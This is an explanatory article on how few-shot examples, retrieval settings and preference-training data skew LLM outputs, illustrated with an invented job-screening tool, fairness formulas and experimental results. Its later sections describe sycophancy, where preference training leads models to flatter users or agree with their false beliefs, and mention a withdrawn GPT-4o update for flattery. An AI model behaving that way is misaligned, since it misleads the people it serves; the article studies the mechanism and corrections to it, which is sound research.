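# How engineers' choices introduce bias: few-shot examples, retrieval indexes and feedback data

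## Three engineering choices and what bias means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, after training on a large body of writing. Most organisations that build products on such models pay to use one from a company such as OpenAI or Google, or download one, rather than train their own. They then adapt it to a job such as answering customers or sorting job applications. Developers write a prompt, often with a few worked examples, and assemble documents for the system to search. Some also train the model further on chosen answers or on people's judgements of its answers. Each of these choices can skew what the system says or decides, whether or not anyone intends it.

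Nobody knows exactly how common each kind of adaptation is. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. All were agents, systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without further training, five trained one further on chosen answers, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. In 79% of the surveyed systems, people wrote the prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that developers make most of their choices in the prompt.

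This invented example combines all three choices in one system. A logistics company receives more applications for warehouse jobs than its recruiters can read, so its developers build a screening tool on a rented model. The prompt contains eight past decisions by recruiters, and the retrieval index contains the company's hiring policies. For each application, the tool recommends "invite" or "reject" and writes a short assessment. Recruiters rate the assessments, and the developers save the ratings to train the model later.

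### The prompt

A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it produces an answer. The user types some of it. The developer writes another part beforehand, usually called the system prompt, which gives standing instructions and is placed before every user's words. OpenAI's current guide, *Prompt engineering*, calls this part the "developer message" and explains that OpenAI's models give it priority over what users write. According to the guide, the message usually has four parts: the assistant's identity and purpose, the rules it should follow, examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and background information.

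Few-shot examples, which papers also call demonstrations, are the worked inputs and answers in that message. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, tested them on a large scale. The researchers put solved examples in front of each question, as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100), and compared the results with those from one example or none. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same throughout, so the examples affected the answers only as text in front of the question.

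A developer can therefore change a system's behaviour in a minute, without a training run, by replacing one example. Nothing requires the developer to test the change. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied instead on live comparisons and users' feedback.

The OpenAI guide illustrates the method with a classifier for product reviews, whose prompt contains one positive review, one neutral and one negative. A developer who takes examples from real records will rarely get such an even mix. The screening tool's prompt contains eight past decisions, of which two are invitations and six are rejections. Three of the eight applicants had trained abroad, and recruiters rejected all three. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt's make-up by the proportion of examples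 from the disadvantaged group (3/8 in the screening tool) and the proportion with the favourable label (2/8). Neither proportion shows that the prompt includes no invited applicant who trained abroad, which looks like its most worrying feature.

### The index

A model's training data stop at some date and do not include a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both limits by fetching documents for each question and giving them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the design and showed that researchers could update a system's knowledge by replacing its document store. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), Kim, Springer and colleagues treat such a system as three replaceable parts: the language model, the document collection, and the embedding model used to search the collection. The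 index is the searchable form of the collection, and engineers make several decisions when they build it.

The screening tool's developers choose which documents to load. They include the hiring handbook and the job descriptions, but not the minutes in which the staff committee objects to the handbook. Software then cuts each document into chunks, because a whole handbook would take up too much of the prompt. Developers measure chunks in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

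The embedding model turns every chunk into a list of numbers. Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so closeness in the numbers stands in for closeness in meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the chunks whose numbers are closest. OpenAI's *Retrieval* uses the example question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet scores 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words but only 28% on embedding similarity.

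The last decision is the cut-off, k. The software ranks the chunks and passes only the top-k to the language model. Lower-ranked chunks have no effect on that answer.

Many of these settings have defaults. OpenAI's service automatically chunks, embeds and indexes every uploaded file. Each chunk has up to 800 tokens, 400 of which repeat the end of the previous chunk, and a search returns at most ten results unless the developer raises the limit. For an older version of its file search, OpenAI also listed a default embedding model, with embeddings shortened to 256 numbers per chunk, and a maximum of 20 chunks. If the logistics company's policies come to 600 chunks, a limit of ten leaves at least 590 of them out of the results of each search.

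### The feedback and fine-tuning data

Unlike prompting and retrieval, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs together with the answers the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists building a dataset "to determine what 'good' looks like" as the first step, so whoever picks the answers decides what counts as good.

Preference optimisation starts from comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined it with supervised fine-tuning to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as annotators, people who label or rate model answers. The annotators wrote the answers they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. Next, the annotators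 ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that an annotator would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model rated highly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result followed "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers.

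A later method, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives an example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer mentions morning clouds and gives a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The other answer says in one sentence that it is not particularly cold. The preferred answer is longer, more exact and more conversational, and the label does not show which of those qualities made it preferred. The screening tool's recruiters create similar pairs whenever they choose between two draft assessments of one applicant.

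Fewer developers will make this choice on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Bias as skew against a reference

In statistics, "bias" is a morally neutral technical term. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on conceptual problems in the study of algorithmic bias, credits Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum with separating that neutral sense from "bias of moral import" in their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) define a technology as biased in the moral sense if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They conclude that neither a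 systematic error with no unfair outcome nor unfair treatment that does not occur systematically counts as bias.

Work on language models needs a broader definition of bias, because a system can lean in ways that wrong no particular group. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes bias in terms of systematic deviations from expected or intended norms. More strictly, bias is skew, meaning a systematic departure of outputs from a stated reference, such as equal treatment, a known base rate or a balance of views. Someone has to choose the reference, and *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) raises the question of according to whom, and for whom, a model counts as "debiased". If the screening tool rejects 75% of a batch from which the recruiters would reject 50%, that is evidence of skew relative to the recruiters' judgement, which may or may not be the right reference. Without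 a reference to compare it with, the 75% rejection rate is not evidence of bias.

A tool like that is skewed towards one answer, whoever the applicant is. A tool without this skew can still treat groups unequally. It might match the recruiters' overall rate but reject suitable people who trained abroad more often than suitable people who trained at home.

Skew of viewpoint can occur even when the tool makes no decision about a person. If a recruiter asks whether foreign certificates should count, the answer is likely to favor one side, even if every sentence in it is true, because the index holds the handbook but not the staff committee's objections. Kim and colleagues measure this kind of skew by scoring each output +1 if it belongs to one side, −1 if it belongs to the other and 0 otherwise, and then averaging the scores. Seven answers for one side, two for the other and one for neither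 give (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. They use the same scale for gender, with questions to which either a man or a woman can be a correct answer, such as a request to name a famous athlete who has broken records, so the answers can be skewed without containing a factual error.

Recruiters' feedback can also skew the tool's style and attitude. If recruiters reward pleasant assessments, the tool may come to praise whatever the recruiter has already written about a candidate. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of similar flattery on a larger scale.

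Unstable accuracy alone is not a form of bias. If reordering the eight examples lowers the tool's accuracy from 80% to 70%, and the extra mistakes are split evenly between wrong invitations and wrong rejections and between the two groups of applicants, the tool has become less reliable but favors neither outcome and neither group. However, a developer ships one particular order. If that order produces more wrong rejections than wrong invitations, the skew affects everyone who applies, even if it would average out over all possible orders.

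A shift in the outputs is not always a fault. The company may decide to favour applicants with a forklift licence and write that rule into the system prompt. The rule may be bad, but people can read it, dispute it and remove it. Researchers also sometimes skew the data on purpose to counter an existing lean. Li and colleagues tested one technique in which the developer flips labels in the prompt, so that an example from the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable outcome appears with a favourable one. An unnoticed skew is different because nobody chose it. For instance, the eight decisions in the screening tool's prompt may act as a policy on foreign training that nobody at the company adopted.

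### Two formulas for unequal treatment

Write A = 1 for an applicant from the advantaged group and A = 0 for one from the disadvantaged group. Y = 1 means that the applicant really is suitable, and Ŷ = 1 that the tool recommends an invitation. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the share of the disadvantaged group whom the tool would invite. Li and colleagues give the two standard measures in this form:

Statistical parity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

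Equal opportunity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)|

Statistical parity compares the groups' invitation rates among all applicants, and equal opportunity compares them among suitable applicants only. For both measures, zero means the rates are equal. The vertical bars remove the sign, so anyone who reports these figures should also say which group fares worse.

Suppose that 100 applicants trained at home, of whom 50 are suitable, and 100 trained abroad, of whom 30 are suitable. Two versions of the screening tool produce these invented results:

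| Version | Applicants trained | Suitable people invited | Unsuitable people invited | All invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at home | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| A | abroad | 24 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 30 of 100 |
| B | at home | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| B | abroad | 18 of 30 | 32 of 70 | 50 of 100 |

Version A has a statistical parity difference of |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.20 and an equal opportunity difference of |0.80 − 0.80| = 0. Version B has the opposite result, with a parity difference of 0 and an equal opportunity difference of |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20.

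Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because of cases like these. They objected that parity, which they call demographic parity, lets a system choose well in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the totals match, as version B does. They also objected that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome. For example, a perfect screening tool would invite 50 people who trained at home and 30 who trained abroad, giving the same parity difference of 0.20 as version A.

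Equal opportunity also has a weakness in hiring because it requires knowing who is suitable, and the company never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. If it uses the recruiters' past verdicts as Y, a difference of zero means only that the tool agrees with the recruiters equally often about the people they liked in each group. Statistical parity doesn't require these verdicts, so it remains useful when they are suspect. Neither measure explains why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests of this type, which use only the group, the outcome and the prediction, cannot distinguish between situations that differ in how the gap arose and perhaps in whether it is fair.

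### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system, and it can enter despite good intentions. Technical bias comes from how designers solve a technical problem. Friedman and colleagues cite computerised voting, where the interface and its long written directions put less educated voters at a disadvantage. Emergent bias appears only in use, often after the users or their circumstances have changed. Their example is American educational software built around competitive games, which can disadvantage pupils from cultures that prize cooperation.

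The few-shot examples in the screening tool can easily introduce pre-existing bias, since they put eight old decisions in the prompt for every new one. The recruiters' ratings can also introduce it if the recruiters already distrust foreign certificates. The index adds technical bias. Suppose the handbook has a rule requiring a national certificate on one page and an exception for foreign equivalents in an annex. If the model receives only the top ten chunks, and the rule is among them but the annex ranks fifteenth, the model sees the rule without the exception, even though the company's written policy is fair.

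The categories overlap, and *Fuck the Algorithm* argues that they are too coarse for current debates. Its example is a system that works badly for people with poor access to technology. That could be pre-existing bias, because the inequality is older than the system, or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged their users. Recruiters' ratings are hard to classify for the same reason. A low rating for an applicant who trained abroad may reflect an old prejudice, or a habit the recruiter picked up from months of reading the tool's recommendations.

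The scheme still helps show when a problem can be found. Friedman and colleagues hold that designers can almost always identify pre-existing and technical bias while they build or install a system, but that emergent bias appears only once real people use it. If the logistics company opens a depot near a border and the share of applicants who trained abroad rises from 3% to 30%, it will be using its old prompt and index on a population that nobody chose them for.

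## Theory: how a small imbalance becomes a larger one

Simple mathematical models can estimate how far an imbalance in the examples, the index or the feedback should shift a system's output. They leave out most of what happens inside a language model, but they give definite numbers and show which assumptions determine whether an imbalance grows.

### Examples as evidence about frequency

Suppose that a language model treats the few-shot examples in its prompt as a sample of the cases it will meet. Three positive reviews and one negative would then be some evidence that positive reviews are common. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let a and b stand for the model's prior, meaning what it would have guessed without examples, measured in imaginary positive and negative cases. After k positives in n examples, the probability that the next case is positive is

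(a + k) / (a + b + n)

If the prior counts as two positive and two negative cases, three positives in four examples give (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 5/8, halfway between the prompt's 75% and the prior's 50%. The screening tool's prompt has two invitations among eight decisions, so the same prior gives (2 + 2)/(4 + 8) = 1/3.

So far the skew has shrunk, but it can grow again when the tool turns a probability into a recommendation. If applications contained no useful information and the tool always gave the more likely answer, a probability of 1/3 would lead it to reject everyone. With real applications, starting odds of 1 to 2 mean that, to be recommended, an applicant needs evidence at least twice as likely to come from a suitable person as from an unsuitable one.

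Suppose that half the applicants are suitable, and that the tool judges each applicant by a score. Scores are normally distributed among both suitable and unsuitable applicants, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. A tool with no lean would invite 50% of applicants. With the lean from the eight examples, it would invite 27%, and the share of suitable applicants invited would fall from 69% to 42%. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, the tool with the lean would still invite 47% of applicants. The mix of examples therefore matters most when suitable and unsuitable applicants are hard to tell apart.

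This assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the model will see, but developers rarely choose them that way. A developer may include three positive reviews because they show three different kinds of praise, and a model that follows the formula will still treat them as evidence that positive reviews are common.

Coin flips offer a clean test because the correct Bayesian answer is known. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models sequences of flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads. All the models initially favoured heads. In models without instruction training, a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on predictions, but as few as three example flips moved them noticeably towards the right value. The updates broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the error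 came from the skewed priors. If that carries over to hiring, a line in the system prompt stating that half of applicants are suitable may affect a model's judgements less than the examples beneath it.

Larger models may shift further than the formula predicts. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 100%. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reported that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, reproduced the Bayesian predictions after training on synthetic tasks. However, both coin flips and these synthetic tasks are very different from job applications.

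The formula depends only on the counts k and n, so the order of the examples should not matter. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related condition called the martingale property. Under this condition, the next prediction, averaged over what the next example might be, should equal the current one. Starting from 5/8, a positive example raises the prediction to 6/9 and a negative one lowers it to 5/9. The average is 5/8 × 6/9 + 3/8 × 5/9, which is 5/8 again. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating, although a model's predictions can still be close to the Bayesian ones.

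Gupta and colleagues got a better fit by discounting older examples a little at each step, so that recent ones count more. With a discount factor of 0.8, the four reviews above give 71% if the negative one comes first and 60% if it comes last. An example's content may matter too. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) treats each example as an update to the expected mix of labels, and predicts a larger shift when the model found the example's label unlikely. One rejection of an obviously strong applicant would then count more than a routine rejection.

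### Retrieval and the top of a ranking

Retrieval magnifies small differences because the language model sees only the top of the ranking. Suppose that similarity scores follow a normal distribution and that documents on one side of an issue score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, perhaps because their wording is closer to the way users ask questions. The advantage grows as the cut-off gets stricter:

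| Share of the other side's documents that pass | Share of the favoured side's documents that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |

An index with equal numbers of documents from each side would therefore return about 63% from the favoured side at the 1% cut-off. This can happen without anyone leaving a document out of the index. The ratios assume that similarity scores follow a normal curve, but real scores may have thicker or thinner tails, which would change the ratios.

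Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example with six job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims assume that exposure, the attention a position receives, falls off as 1/log(1 + position). If the top position's exposure is set to 1, the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, although the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. They describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, which matches the 0.32-point difference, but relative to the men's exposure the women get 45% less. In a retrieval system that returned only the top three results, the women would get no exposure.

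A skew can also grow when all the documents are equally relevant. Suppose 60% of them take one side and the software in effect draws five at random. That side will hold the majority in the top five about 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With ten results, the larger side has a majority 63% of the time, the smaller side 17%, and 20% are ties. These are rates across many questions. Retrieval usually returns the same chunks for the same question, so everyone who asks it in the same words gets the same majority.

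The calculation assumes independent draws, but indexes often contain near-copies of one text, and these tend to rank together. In the extreme case, where all five chunks repeat one document, the larger side wins only 60% of the time, but every answer draws on only one side.

It is more doubtful that the language model's answer follows the majority of what it reads. If answers instead reflected the two sides in proportion, a 60% share would stay at 60% on average. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to proportion, as it found that output bias was roughly a weighted sum of the lean at each rank. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), bias in the answers did not directly track the share of stereotyped documents retrieved, which fits neither assumption well.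 The arithmetic of the cut-off is therefore more certain than any rule for how the model uses the chunks it receives.

### From annotators' choices to a reward

Feedback has the best-developed theory of the three, and the largest predicted effects. It starts with a model of how people choose between two answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a fixed score r, the reward, and adds random noise whenever someone judges it. The answer with the higher noisy score wins. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out what follows if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then

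P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Solving for the reward gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If annotators favour a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Only the gap matters, because adding the same number to every reward leaves P unchanged.

Preference optimisation then looks for answers with high rewards. With no restraint, it would give the best-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even a 51% majority would then take everything. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) for the new one. Training maximises

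Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong pressure towards high rewards.

The solution takes only a few steps. Define a candidate model

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The term β ln Z does not depend on π, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best choice is π = π\*. Each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this result to derive direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same optimum.

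The rule multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one by exp(gap/β). Because exp(gap) is the annotators' ratio of 55 to 45, this multiplier is (55/45)^(1/β), or about 7.4 when β = 0.1. If the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, its odds of flattering rise from 0.25 to 1.86, so the trained model flatters in about 65% of its answers.

| β | Flattering answers after training, if annotators favour flattery 55 to 45 | If they favour plain answers 55 to 45 |
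|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.1, the model flatters more often than the annotators preferred flattery. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if the starting model gives two answers the same probability, training with β = 0.1 turns an 80–20 preference between them into probabilities of 99.9999% and 0.0001%.

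Their remedy is to split the KL penalty in two, with one setting for variety and another for closeness to the starting model. With suitable settings, the trained model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences, weighted by the starting model's existing tendencies. Xiao and colleagues derived a similar term and tested a version of it on two models. It brought the models' output 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

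Proportion is not always the right target, however. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate among raters in a widely used preference dataset and note that much of it may be noise. When disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, giving the majority extra weight corrects some of them. But the formula gives the majority the same extra weight whether raters share a weakness for flattery or an ability to spot the better answer.

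The percentages in the table are limits, because the formula assumes that the reward model reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly and that training runs until it reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier. The table also gives every flattering answer the same reward, which is unrealistic.

### When preference training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop that last simplification. By sycophancy they mean agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let A = 1 for an answer that agrees and A = 0 for one that corrects the user, and let w = exp(r/β) be the weight that training puts on an answer. (Their β is the inverse of the one used above, so larger values there mean more pressure.) The paper's central result is

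change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights.

The proof is short. After training, the rate of agreement is the weighted average E[A·w] / E[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], leaves (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / E[w], and the top line is the definition of covariance. If p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change becomes

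p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w]

The flattery example fits this form, with p = 0.2, m₁ = 7.44 and m₀ = 1. The change is 0.16 × 6.44 / 2.29 = 0.45, which raises 20% to 65%, as before.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that a model confident in its own knowledge is almost immune. This is true of the absolute change under moderate pressure. A model that agrees with a false claim in 0.1% of its answers would do so in 0.7% at β = 0.1, but in about 5% at β = 0.05.

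Under weak pressure the condition simplifies, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The paper traces this gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over those comparisons, where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer.

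Agreeing answers can win more often than corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is crude and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so training on these judgements under weak pressure would reduce sycophancy.

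Stronger pressure reverses the result. At β = 0.1, each tactful answer has a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, against 1 for a correction, and the crude answers have almost none. The average weight of agreement is about 52, so a starting agreement rate of 20% rises to 93%, nearly all of it tactful. The paper warns that a few high-reward answers can reverse the direction of the effect in this way, and gives an example in which sycophancy falls under strong pressure. Since developers typically use small values of β, an auditor who checks only average rewards could get the direction wrong.

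The fitted reward also follows annotators' preferences less closely when their choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

To test how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, the researchers used prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to an earlier answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell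 on the others, as the theory predicts. One weakness is that the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different system prompts, so the rewards may partly reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀

In the flattery example, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 7.44, or 0.20, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves the rate at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary training. It does not remove the starting model's sycophancy. It also requires software that can reliably detect agreement during training, and knowledge of which beliefs are false. They did not train a model with the penalty,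 but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in it. The screening tool collects ratings this way if recruiters add their own notes on a candidate and then rate the assessment.

### When a skew shrinks

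The same formulas show when training or retrieval reduces a skew. If annotators prefer plain answers by only 55 to 45, training at β = 0.1 cuts flattery from 20% to 3%. A small, consistent preference for plain answers is as powerful as an equally small preference for flattery, so modest improvements in annotators' judgments could have large effects.

A skew can also grow during training and still be smaller than the annotators' skew. In the flattery example with β = 0.2, the trained model flatters in 41% of its answers, twice as often as before training but less often than the annotators, who chose flattery 55% of the time. The model stays below 55% until β falls to about 0.13.

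In retrieval, an advantage in similarity can offset an imbalance in the index. Suppose that 60% of the documents take one side, but the other side's documents score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. If only the top 1% of documents are retrieved, the larger side supplies only about 47% of them. Adding documents to balance the index could skew results that had been almost even.

Few-shot examples reduce a skew when they favor the outcome that the model's prior makes less likely. If the prior is equivalent to six rejections and two invitations, four examples, three of them invitations, raise the probability of an invitation from 25% to (2 + 3)/(8 + 4), or about 42%.

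Studies of machine learning in general give no simple rule for when bias grows. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises research in which amplification depended on model capacity, training set size and training length, and did not rise or fall steadily as the training set grew.

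## Experiments on the labels, order and position of few-shot examples

The order of few-shot examples can greatly change a model's accuracy, which would not happen if the examples acted only as evidence about frequency. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with four solved examples before each sentence. They drew ten sets of examples and tested every order of each set. In the most extreme case, reordering the same four examples raised accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

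### Three biases in GPT-3

GPT-3 leaned towards the label that appeared most often in the prompt (majority label bias), towards labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and towards words that were common in its training data (common token bias).

The last example could outweigh the more common label. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half were positive. Weighting older examples slightly less, as fitted the coin flips, cannot produce this, because the negative example outweighs the three positives before it only if each example counts for less than about 54% as much as the next.

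Majority label bias can make a model less accurate with one example than with none. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that drops like this happened because the model kept repeating the label of its only example.

Common token bias depends on the labels' names. The 14 categories were equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A developer who renames "reject" to "decline" could therefore affect a tool's rejection rate without changing any of the examples.

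### Contextual calibration

These biases mostly shifted all of GPT-3's probabilities in one direction. The model often still scored good reviews higher than bad ones, but a cutoff of 50% didn't separate them well. With one prompt, the model made frequent mistakes because too many reviews scored above 50% positive. A cutoff of 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled test cases. Contextual calibration estimates one without them. The developer keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should score it 50% positive. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 scored it 61.8% positive, which leaves 38.2% for negative. The developer then divides that lean out of every later answer:

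score(label) = P(label, given the review) / P(label, given "N/A")

and takes the label with the higher score. A review that the model rates 58% positive gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, this amounts to raising the threshold from 50% to 61.8%. The correction belongs to one exact prompt, and the developer has to repeat the measurement after changing or reordering the examples. In the experiments, which averaged three content-free inputs, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made results more even across prompts.

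Later work has found limits to the method. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it considers only the first token of a label, so it could not distinguish "invite to interview" from "invite to trial shift". *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that calibration corrected for misleading prompts in an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap in a task about categories.

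The method is also poorly suited to models that reason before they answer. Thieffry and Martinc (2026) observe in *Assessing Readability with LLMs* that such a model has already chosen its rating by the time it writes the label. Nearly all the probability is then on one label, so calibration can correct little.

Calibration also assumes that a blank input should get equal scores for each label. But if a company can invite only a quarter of its applicants, a 25% chance of an invitation may be a better reference for a blank application than 50%.

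### Order compared with selection

Developers usually put more thought into which examples to use than into their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, varied the two separately. For each task they built ten sets of examples, arranged each set in ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.25 percentage points when they changed the set and 1.97 when they reordered a fixed set. Selection affected accuracy 9% more than order did in classification tasks, and 46% more in tasks where the model had to write out a solution, such as maths problems.

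These effects are smaller than the GPT-3 result. If accuracy is normally distributed across orders with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart, compared with 39 points for GPT-3. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the newer models and GPT-3, because the 6-point gap is based on an average while the 39-point gap is an extreme case.

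Fourteen of the 15 models were open ones with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The other was GPT-5-nano, the only GPT-5 model in the study. The order of examples affected it slightly more than their selection did (0.0234 against 0.0198), which was true of only one other model. The researchers did not find an order that developers could simply copy, since the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average order on another.

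### Position and format

In a chat system, the developer also decides where the examples go. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks. In question-answering tasks, moving the block from just before the user's question to after it changed over 30% of answers without making them more correct.

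Larger models' answers generally changed less when the examples were moved. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block of examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but fewer than 10% from the 70-billion version. Placing the examples early usually gave the best accuracy, but on school maths problems the larger Llama did better with them at the very end.

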